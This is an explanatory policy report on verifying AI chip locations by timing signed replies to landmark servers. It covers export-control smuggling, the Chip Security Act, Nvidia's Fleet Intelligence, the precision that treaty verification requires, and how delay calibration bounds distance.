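# Using signal delays to verify that AI chips stay in declared treaty facilities

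## How chip location checks arose from export control

Delay-based location verification times a computer chip's reply to a message to work out the farthest the chip could be from a known place. Policy researchers proposed it for AI chips in 2024, mainly to catch people smuggling American chips into China. Parties to an AI treaty could also use it to confirm that a state's chips stay inside its declared data centers. No such treaty exists yet, and nearly all the work on chip location so far has focused on smuggling.

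An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the US company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Operators mount the chips in servers and house the servers in data centers, buildings, often very large, that supply power, cooling and network connections. The chips normally have no antenna or internet connection of their own. Whatever a chip sends goes out through its host computer and then the building's network, and the chip's owner usually controls both.

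The US government decides which of these chips American firms may sell abroad, and to whom. It has the most control before the sale. Afterwards, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the rules, has little information to work with. In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the proposal that started the current debate, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In it, Brass and Aarne wrote that export officials had no accurate and reliable way to learn where chips end up being used.

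Smugglers usually route AI chips to China through a third country such as Malaysia, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor there imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, ready to go into a data center. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

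### The anti-smuggling check

Suppose a buyer has declared a chip to be in Malaysia. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place in the region, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have guessed. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. If no part of China is within that distance, the chip is not in China.

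The signature ties the timing to one chip through attestation, a cryptographic proof of which chip is replying, made with a secret key held in the chip. As long as the key stays secret, no other chip can produce the answer. The check needs both attestation, to identify the chip, and the delay, to give information about its location. It would also need a chip registry to compare the answer with, which would record each chip's identity, owner and declared location. IAPS likens this to mobile phone networks, which read a phone's identity number when the phone registers and compare it with a list of stolen handsets.

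Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated the check on Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmark servers rented from Google's cloud. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key. If he is right, the check would mainly require software and landmark servers.

IAPS has given two estimates of the cost, and they don't fit together well. The first was under $1 million to set up and run a software-only scheme for several years. The later one, which Transformer quotes, is for 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher estimate is very small compared with a billion dollars of chips smuggled in a quarter.

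### Why satellite positioning and IP addresses lost out

The obvious alternative is satellite positioning, which phones use. A receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, with a precision of about 3 to 100 meters in most cases, according to IAPS. No delay measurement over the internet is nearly as precise.

Satellite positioning signals are weak and often fail to get through the walls of a data center. They are also easy to fake, with equipment that IAPS estimates can cost as little as $200. A receiver calculates its position from the signals that reach it, and someone who has smuggled a rack of GPUs can control those signals. A roof antenna would solve the reception problem but wouldn't prevent faking, since the owner could run the cable to a box that generates false signals.

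Locating a chip by its IP address fails for a related reason. Networks use IP addresses to deliver data, and commercial databases match these addresses to places. IAPS groups this method with locating a device by nearby cell towers or wifi routers, and puts their accuracy at 50 to 500 meters under good conditions. But IP addresses depend on protocols that were not designed to prevent deception. An owner in Shenzhen can send a chip's traffic through a rented machine in Kuala Lumpur, and the verifier will see a Malaysian address. Using cell towers or wifi would typically also require an antenna on the chip.

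IAPS thinks these methods are probably good enough for an owner who badly fears exposure, such as an international company under close supervision, but are inadequate against anyone with a moderate or strong motive to cheat.

Delay-based checks gave up precision to gain security. IAPS's comparison puts their precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and other conditions, but the measurement relies more on physics than on the owner's word. The owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but making it look nearer is hard. IAPS warns that technically advanced adversaries could still manipulate the result. It thought that delay checks combined with a registry would make large-scale cheating impractical for most actors other than nation-states. That exception is tolerable for export control but matters more for a treaty, where the party under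 inspection is a nation-state.

### The Chip Security Act

The idea of checking chip locations reached Congress in May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the House version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), on May 15. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification on advanced chips.

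The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) linked the bill's new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The article described a voice vote, but *UNANIMOUS*, from Bill Huizenga's office, gives the count as 42 to 0.

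The committee's text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a broadly defined "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which is less than the location-tracking mandate people often describe. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Its first example is a periodic on-site audit or inventory at the buyer's premises. Timed pings are another option. Rehman, who warns readers that he or she has no legal training, reads the text as requiring only one mechanism, chosen by Commerce. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists facility inspections, pings and company attestations (companies' own declarations, not cryptographic ones) as alternatives. The Act could therefore become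 law, and exporters could comply with it, without anyone timing a reply from a chip.

The bill's deadlines also grew longer as it went through the committee. The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement, and the 2026 version gives it a year. An assessment of stronger mechanisms moved from one year after enactment to two, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require them, if it chose to. Rehman also objects to the inspections, because an owner who can predict a periodic visit has time to move chips before it. Another clause would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record made compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a treaty later. This seems right, because a state can't check declared locations against a record that doesn't exist, and rebuilding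 one years after the sales would be laborious.

By July 2026 lawmakers were moving to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, and Beijing had denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The choice of bill matters because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed. He gave it on December 3, according to Faisal, who reported the next day that congressional leaders could release the final text within days. At that point the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but its exact wording was still unsettled.

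### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring GPUs across data centers. According to The Decoder, which drew on a Reuters report, customers could choose to install a location feature that used the GPUs' built-in security functions. It inferred which country a chip was in from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, with accuracy comparable to that of other internet-based services. Nvidia presented the product as a way for operators to monitor the health and inventory of their machines, and said little about smuggling.

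Nvidia was far more direct a year later. In a press release of November 30, 2026, it said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers" and described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, so the requirement leaves out large general cloud companies and all buyers that run chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, though a single large training site can hold that many. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites in person after shipment, so it evidently doesn't treat the software as a substitute for visits.

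This is in tension with what the industry had been telling Congress. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" in a letter and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association went further, calling the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

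Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, heard a different position from Nvidia in private. He told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's account of the interview. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one lawmaker's recollection, and Foster has a stake in the bill. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia decided to make its software compulsory for a class of customers, which makes his account easy to believe, at least for locating chips by country.

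The industry also worries that, even if location checks are feasible, foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American server, and some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. The check doesn't require a backdoor or a remote off switch, and it doesn't expose the data a chip is processing, but buyers would have to be convinced of this.

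### From countries to buildings

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip measures, said exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to," according to Faisal. The Act's test is whether someone has diverted a chip to a destination of concern. Both are questions about countries, and a rough location is often enough to answer them. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 kilometers from the nearest part of mainland China, so a landmark server there could rule out China even if it could only locate a chip to within 500 kilometers. That circle also includes Singapore and parts of Sumatra and southern Thailand, but an export official may not care which of these places the chip is in.

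IAPS distinguished two kinds of location check from the beginning. It treated showing that a chip is not in a restricted country as a narrow problem, close enough to solved that the feature was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. Confirming that a chip is where a registry lists it was part of a more general problem, with several issues still unresolved. A treaty verifier faces an especially demanding version of this second problem, because the declared location is a single building and the host state may have good reasons to want some of its chips in another building across the road, which may be off limits to inspectors. The verifier needs to know whether a tool made to identify a chip's country can also identify its building.

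## Deciding what a treaty check must prove

No treaty yet specifies where states may keep AI chips, but researchers have sketched several possible agreements and ways to verify them. In most of these, a state reports where its chips are and lets outsiders confirm the report. The proposals differ on the smallest group of hidden chips that would matter, which largely determines how precise a location check must be.

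### What the proposals ask of chip locations

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines a possible AI treaty that borrows the methods of nuclear inspection. States would give an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and keep the list up to date. They could keep data-center chips only in production sites, data centers, storage facilities and facilities that destroy old chips. Chips could also be in transit between these sites for a limited time. Baker offers this as an illustration, not a policy recommendation.

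A delay check would cover only part of that list, because a chip in a warehouse, on a truck or waiting for destruction is normally switched off and can't reply to a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) likewise point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method can't cover exported chips until a data center has installed and connected them. Other rules have to cover the rest. For example, Baker suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum time before shipping it on. Otherwise, an operator could answer every request to see a particular chip by saying it had just been shipped.

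In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) emphasize tracking chips continuously. A verifier would establish each chip's location once, either from the state's own report and a visit or by following the chip from the factory, and then monitor it. They think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centers, few of which contain AI chips, and advances in distributed training may let several small sites act as one. They would also like states to gather their chips in fewer buildings, so there are fewer to guard. They include timing pings among their tools but call the method "relatively low precision" and expect it to need two to four years of development.

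The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. The draft's consolidation rule applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if they were in one building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

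Each state would have 120 days to find all such clusters, list them and bring them into declared facilities. The list would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days. To move any chips, the state would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval from the treaty's technical body, and inspectors could watch the move. A large data center could stay where it is, under its present owner, but the owners of small clusters might have to put them in a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips because, according to the draft, current chips aren't secure enough for remote checks alone.

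*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, starts from what the chips are doing. A verifier would need to show that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier would have to account for the use of every known AI data center and show that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. In this scheme, knowing where chips are is a means to that accounting rather than a separate goal, since a verifier can hardly account for the work of chips that have left the building.

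Baker and colleagues use "large-scale computing" to mean thousands of chips running for months, which is far above a limit of 16 chips. Thousands of missing chips would fill a hall, but a verifier enforcing the 16-chip limit may have to find a single rack.

### Why confirming the country is not enough

A rough location often satisfies an export official but is of little use to a treaty verifier. The host state has the chips legally and controls the land, roads and networks around them. It could move some of them to a military base, a disused factory or an unreported hall next to the declared one, and use them there in secret. These sites are all in the right country, so the chips would still pass a check that confirmed only the country.

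A somewhat finer check, accurate to within 10 kilometers, wouldn't solve this. A circle of that radius around Ashburn, Virginia, would include most of the world's densest cluster of data centers.

Another export check that Avellar and Grunewald describe has the same problem. Officials would pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Arriving on time is good evidence that a chip was in the country, since a smuggler would struggle to get it back that quickly. But a host state that had hidden the chip 50 kilometers from its declared site could drive it to the inspectors the same day.

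A treaty check also faces a stronger opponent than an export check does. Avellar and Grunewald reasonably count an export check as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, but Scher and Thiergart assume a state that may spend billions of dollars to evade treaty checks.

### Five claims and the distances behind them

A location check might show that a chip is not in country X, is in country Y, is on declared campus Z, is in a given hall on that campus, or has not left since the last check. These claims need very different measurements. A signal delay limits how far the chip can be from a landmark server, so the chip must be inside a circle around that server. The check rules out country X if the circle does not touch X. It proves that the chip is in a particular country, campus or hall only if the circle, or the overlap of several circles, fits inside that place.

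Large AI campuses are a few kilometers across. The Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, covers roughly 1,000 acres, equivalent to a square 2 kilometers on a side. Meta announced a 2,250-acre site for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, equivalent to a square about 3 kilometers on a side. In Ashburn, by contrast, competing companies have built data centers on neighboring plots, often within 100 or 200 meters of each other and sometimes with only a road between them. Data centers can also be close to national borders. A strait about a kilometer wide in places separates Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state that has become one of Southeast Asia's main data-center hubs.

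| Claim | What the check must rule out | Rough resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is not in country X | Everywhere in X | Up to 2,000 km for a server in Kuala Lumpur ruling out mainland China; much finer near a border |
| It is in country Y | Everywhere outside Y | Hundreds of km in the middle of a large country; a few km or less in southern Johor |
| It is on declared campus Z | The nearest building outside the fence | 1 to 1.5 km from the center of a campus like Abilene or Hyperion; 100 m or less in Ashburn |
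| It is in a given hall | The next hall, corridor or storeroom | About 10 m |
| It has not left since the last check | A trip to another site and back | The same distance as for the campus or hall, with checks closer together than a move would take |

No treaty proposal sets these figures. They follow from the geography, and a treaty could make them easier to meet. If a campus stands in open farmland, the circle can extend beyond the fence with little harm, provided satellite images show no building there that could house and power a cluster. The check then needs to resolve only the distance to the nearest such building, which might be 10 kilometers away. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the technical body ask a state to consolidate its chips further. It would make sense for these requests to favor isolated campuses, although the draft's own reason for consolidation is to keep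 the number of sites manageable.

Even establishing exactly whether a chip is on the campus may not be enough. Baker lists several ways an operator could hide chips inside a declared data center: mixing them in with reported ones, putting them in rooms that supposedly hold none, building a secret room, or moving them around during an inspection. If the treaty's monitoring covers only certain halls, it will miss a registered chip in any other hall, even though the chip never left the campus.

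A treaty check must limit how long a chip could be away undetected, as well as how far it could move. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days for a training run of 10²² operations, the size above which their draft treaty requires approval. The same chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, above which the draft bans training. At the same efficiency, 1,600 H100s would reach the banned level in 7.3 days, and 16,000 would reach it in under 18 hours. A state could therefore remove a large group of chips, finish a prohibited run and return them between updates of the chip register, which are 90 days apart. Inspectors on site would probably notice. If delay checks were the only safeguard, the gap between them would have to be shorter than the time needed to unplug a server, drive it to another building and start it again, which might be only a few hours.

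Published judgments of feasibility often don't distinguish between these claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates software-based location tracking as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and describes location tracking as critical for both export controls and treaties. The main evidence for the rating is the IAPS study, which was about export controls. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* lists "(coarse or fine) geolocation" among the things that can be verified now or soon. That may well be true of coarse geolocation, but whether it is true of fine geolocation depends on which row of the table "fine" refers to, and the brief doesn't specify a distance.

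### Testing a known position

The treaty verifier has a large advantage because the host state has declared where the chips should be. Someone looking for a smuggled chip may have no idea where it is, and has to collect delays from many landmark servers to estimate its most likely position, with no guarantee that the chip is there. The treaty verifier starts with an address and probably a site plan. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a precedent, since it came with a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and site diagrams.

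With a declared address, the verifier only has to check whether a reply came back fast enough to show that the chip is at that site. It can put a landmark server where it will be most useful, time chips that inspectors have seen in place, and decide in advance how fast a reply has to be. One well-placed server may then work better than dozens scattered across a continent. A slow reply wouldn't prove that a chip had moved, because a busy network also causes delays. But the treaty could require the host to explain repeated slow replies, which would give it a reason to keep the connection fast.

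The verifier can also negotiate access. Treaty parties could agree to put landmark servers next to a declared facility or facility beacons inside it, whereas an export agency can't easily put its own equipment in a private building abroad.

States may object that these checks expose too much. The UN board warns that even basic information such as location could give away other strategic secrets. Baker is more optimistic, because nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Scher and Thiergart say one benefit of remote checks is that they could reveal only a chip's general location. This matters little for a declared facility, since the host has already given the address, though a state might still want to hide how it arranges its chips inside.

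### Undeclared chips and hidden uses

The host state could have chips that it never registered, even if every chip in the registry replied on time, from the right hall, every hour. A verifier can't send a challenge to a chip it doesn't know about.

Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. States that cheated built undeclared facilities, which an inspection system designed around declared ones repeatedly missed. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA began investigating secret sites mainly or entirely because of tips from national intelligence agencies. Cheating with AI chips could easily follow the same pattern, because better checks at declared facilities give a state more reason to cheat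 elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a hidden site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Location checks would help indirectly, because a verifier who had a complete record of every chip made and could locate each one would know that none were hidden. But millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. If a state had a million chips, a 1 percent error in the records would leave 10,000 unaccounted for.

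A location check does not show what a chip is computing. A chip's signed reply would place it in the same hall whether it was answering customers' questions or training a banned model. This is why Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location and its use as separate things to verify. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need to know where chips are before they can check how anyone is using them, so a location check would still be a necessary start. For checking use, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what clusters are doing, but it does not cover undeclared computing.

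The UN board points out that AI developers can get around location-based checks by renting data-center capacity in another jurisdiction. A developer could then do prohibited work abroad without hiding any chips, while every chip in the inspected state stayed in its declared facility.

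## Turning a delay into a distance limit

Timing a chip's reply is easy. It is harder to say what the delay proves, because distance accounts for only part of it.

### The exchange step by step

In a follow-up memo to its 2024 proposal, IAPS describes how the exchange could run over the internet. The chip's owner first has to adjust the data center's firewall, which would normally block the messages. The machine that holds the chip then contacts a landmark server and opens an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Both sides identify themselves with signed certificates. The chip's certificate dates from the chip's manufacture and is stored in a protected component. The landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the declared location, which then open their own connections. These steps take several messages in each direction,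 but they don't affect the measurement because timing hasn't started yet.

Each landmark then sends its random challenge and measures the round-trip time until the chip's signed reply arrives. The landmark can check the signature afterwards. It needs a new number for every challenge, because an owner who knew the number in advance could have the chip sign it early and have a machine next to the landmark send back the signature almost at once.

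The memo suggests taking about 20 timings in a row and keeping only the smallest. This step comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for checking where the computers in blockchain networks are. The system uses UDP, a simple internet protocol that, unlike the more common TCP, doesn't spend time acknowledging each message.

Using only the fastest of 20 replies is justified because congestion, a busy processor or an indirect route can make a reply late, but nothing can make it arrive before a signal could have covered the distance. A single fast reply is therefore enough to set the limit, and slower ones don't weaken it. An average would also give a valid limit, but a looser one.

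Each landmark's smallest round-trip time is converted into the radius of a circle centered on the landmark. If every circle is valid, the chip must be where they all overlap. The memo proposes repeating the procedure over hours or days and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings continue.

Who starts the exchange matters more for a treaty than for export control. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS ask exporters or owners to start it, but a host state that chose the time could first return a relocated chip to its declared facility. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a design for AI chips with a built-in 5G radio, instead has the verifier send challenges at random times, which suits a treaty better.

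Another design choice is whether the chip or the landmark does the timing. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a chip with suitable security hardware could time a landmark's replies itself, then prove that it was in an allowed area without revealing its location more exactly. That would appeal to a private owner. Under a treaty, however, the landmark should do the timing, because the host would gain little from the added privacy and the verifier would otherwise have to trust a clock in the host's possession.

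### From round-trip time to distance

Suppose the chip is at distance D from the landmark and no signal can travel faster than v. The challenge needs at least D / v to reach the chip, and the reply needs at least as long to come back. If the chip and its host computer also need at least r to produce the reply, the round-trip time T can't be less than 2D / v + r. Rearranging gives the distance limit:

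D ≤ v × (T − r) / 2

Light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond in ordinary glass fiber and about 300 in a vacuum. The table gives the distance limit at both speeds with r set to zero, which treats the whole delay as travel time.

| Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 100 microseconds | 10 km | 15 km |
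| 10 microseconds | 1 km | 1.5 km |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | 150 m |

A landmark in the middle of a campus the size of Abilene's would need to measure a round trip of about 10 microseconds to confirm that a chip is on the campus. Telling one hall from the next, at a resolution of 10 meters, would require a round trip of 0.1 microseconds or less. A round trip of more than 200 milliseconds cannot rule out any place on Earth, even assuming the signal travels at fiber speed, because no two places are much more than 20,000 kilometers apart.

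Halving the round-trip time gives a valid distance limit even if the two journeys take different times, because each takes at least D / v. The two times often differ on the internet, as Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot point out in *CPV* (2015), and the limit can then be looser than necessary. If the challenge took 2 milliseconds to arrive and the reply took 8, the round trip would give a limit of 1,000 kilometers in fiber, whereas the outward journey alone would give 400. But the usual ways of timing one journey need an honest, synchronized clock at the far end, which a treaty verifier doesn't have.

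### The host computer's share of the delay

The verifier may subtract only r, the guaranteed minimum response time, because the host state might be able to eliminate any delay beyond that. If replies typically take 2 milliseconds to produce and the verifier subtracts the full 2 milliseconds, a state that cuts the time to 1 millisecond can move the chip 100 kilometers farther away without changing the round-trip time.

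Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose a method with an extreme version of this problem. It identifies a GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key, using a test that takes about 2.9 seconds on an Nvidia H200. They warn that an owner might overclock the chip or optimize the test, and use the time saved to hide a move. Running the test 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for the signal to travel another 2,900 kilometers of fiber in each direction.

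Where the verifier can't guarantee any minimum, the safe course is to set r to zero and accept a larger circle. How much larger depends on the delays inside the server. Rajaraman and colleagues allow about 10 microseconds for their chip to encrypt its reply, which would add only a kilometer to the limit in fiber. But their design puts the radio in the same package as the GPU, so the message never passes through the host computer. In today's servers, the host's central processor (CPU) handles the exchange because, according to the IAPS memo, most AI chips can't run it themselves. The message passes through a network card, an operating system and drivers on its way to the GPU and back, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that these add delays that vary from one reply to the next. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the limit in fiber.

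A verifier can't solve this by timing the attestation that chips already offer. *EnclaveX (2026)* reports that, in a test on a server with an H200, full attestation of the CPU and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, even though both ends of the exchange were on the same machine. If that delay were treated as travel time, it would correspond to 116,000 kilometers, nearly three times the Earth's circumference. The standard deviation alone, 31 milliseconds, would correspond to about 3,100 kilometers. Full attestation takes much longer than a bare signature because it collects and checks evidence about the whole machine.

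If the GPU proves its identity once, slowly, and the CPU answers the timed challenges, the delay limits only the distance to the CPU. The GPU could be in another building, connected by a long cable. The memo therefore allows the CPU only to pass on messages that the GPU has signed, never to produce its own or copy the GPU's credentials. It adds that newer products with the CPU and GPU side by side limit how far apart the two can be.

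Rajaraman and colleagues' protocol contains a better compromise. The chip and the verifier agree on a temporary key, sign that agreement with their permanent keys, then use the temporary key for quick replies. This could work for a treaty check as long as the temporary key stays inside the GPU and the GPU has to use it to answer a fresh challenge during the timed exchange.

### Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai

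The 2024 proposal from IAPS gives an example using real network delays. A Japanese company installs a chip in central Tokyo, about 400 kilometers from the nearest landmark, which is in Osaka. Messages between data centers in the two cities took an average of 4.665 milliseconds one way, or 9.33 milliseconds round trip. A signal at fiber speed can travel at most 933 kilometers each way in that time, so the chip can be no farther than that from Osaka.

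Shanghai is roughly 1,365 kilometers from Osaka, so the measurement excludes it. It also narrowly excludes the rest of China, whose nearest territory, a corner of Jilin province by the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 kilometers away. Part of North Korea is within the distance limit. IAPS dismisses the possibility that the chip is there because the country's internet connections are so poor, which is reasonable but doesn't rely on the limit.

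In a second version, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, which raises the distance limit to 4,848 kilometers. That circle includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The verifier can no longer prove that the chip is outside China, but it hasn't shown that the chip is in China either.

The first result also depends on the assumed speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the same delay of 4.665 milliseconds gives a limit of about 1,400 kilometers, which puts Shanghai back inside the circle.

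Even at fiber speed, the distance limit in this example is about 2.3 times the true distance, a ratio known as path stretch. The circle covers all of Honshu, Japan's main island, along with Fukuoka and Seoul, so a treaty verifier can't use it to distinguish the declared data center from any other in Tokyo or one in Osaka.

Sheng and colleagues ask how far the machine could be from its declared site, a form of the question that suits a treaty. If a landmark is at distance s from the declared site and the limit is D, the machine could be up to D − s from the site in the direction away from the landmark, and up to D + s in the direction toward the landmark and past it. For the Tokyo chip, these distances are about 530 kilometers into the Pacific and about 1,330 kilometers to the southwest.

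Landmarks on other sides of the site rule out different parts of this area. If a second landmark in Sendai, 300 kilometers north of Tokyo, had the same path stretch, its limit would be about 700 kilometers. The overlap of the two circles would exclude Fukuoka and Seoul but still contain Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka, and nearly all the data centers in those three cities.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this kind of exclusion on a rented cloud machine. The circles ruled out 9 of 11 decoy data-center sites around the world and kept the true one. One of the 169 landmark machines that answered reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible because its registered position was too far away. Its operator had evidently given the wrong location. Distance limits depend on accurate landmark positions, so treaty inspectors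 have good reason to install or survey the landmarks themselves.

### Choosing the speed

The fiber figure is right for ordinary fiber, which carries almost all long-distance internet traffic. But a state could send the reply by radio, by laser between satellites, or through hollow-core fiber, which guides light through air instead of glass. Signals travel at close to vacuum speed in all three, so a limit calculated at fiber speed could be too small, and the chip could be outside the circle drawn from that limit. A limit calculated at vacuum speed holds for every route because no signal can travel faster.

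Assuming that signals travel at vacuum speed is more secure than assuming fiber speed, but it increases the radius by half and the area of the circle by a factor of 2.25. After experimenting with real network delays, IAPS roughly estimated that landmarks using vacuum speed might fail to confirm honest chips in perhaps more than half of cases. The failure rate would depend on how far the landmarks are from the chips and how large an area the check allows.

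Chips in their declared facilities can fail the check because ordinary internet routes are often indirect. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York, 7,500 kilometers away, that might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering 11,050 kilometers. Average round trips from Seoul took about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and 349 to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Detours enlarge the circle of possible locations whichever signal speed the verifier assumes. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum enlarges it further, because the verifier has to allow for a faster link that an honest owner didn't use.

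An anti-smuggling check can reasonably assume that signals travel at fiber speed. A smuggler would need special links to beat it, and IAPS notes that switching a signal from fiber to radio or laser and back also adds delay. The assumption is harder to justify for a treaty verifier, which may be checking distances of only a few kilometers, where a radio link is cheap and easy to build. The verifier should assume vacuum speed and recover the lost precision by moving the landmark closer and having the host provide a direct connection.

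### Calibration and location estimates

Real messages rarely travel at the speed of light in fiber, but a distance limit should still assume that speed. If it assumed a typical speed, a chip with a better connection than usual could be farther away than the limit allows. Abdou and colleagues mention a common approximation for the internet, four-ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 133 kilometers per millisecond. For the Tokyo chip, this gives 620 kilometers, which is closer to the true distance of 400 kilometers than the 933 calculated from the speed of light in fiber.

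Calibration is a more careful way to turn a delay into a distance limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts systems that use one fixed ratio of delay to distance with those that fit a function to local conditions. To fit the function, landmarks at known locations time messages to each other. Each pair of landmarks supplies a delay and a known distance, and with enough pairs a landmark can plot how far away machines with a given delay tend to be.

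Sheng and colleagues draw their curve along the outer edge of these points, so that it gives the greatest distance observed for each delay and never falls as the delay rises. In their data, machines with a round trip of 30 milliseconds were about 400 to 1,500 kilometers away, while the fiber rule would allow up to 3,000. The tighter curve helps honest owners because it confirmed 95 percent of machines to within 1,000 kilometers of their claimed positions, compared with 67 percent for the fiber rule.

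The distance limit depends on which servers the landmark has measured. Sheng and colleagues at first considered calibrating each landmark only against servers within 2,000 kilometers, but found that some servers farther away had shorter delays than some within that range. A cheater at one of those distant locations would have appeared closer than they were. Sheng and colleagues added the fast distant servers, some of them 3,500 kilometers away, and the resulting curve allowed longer distances for the same delay.

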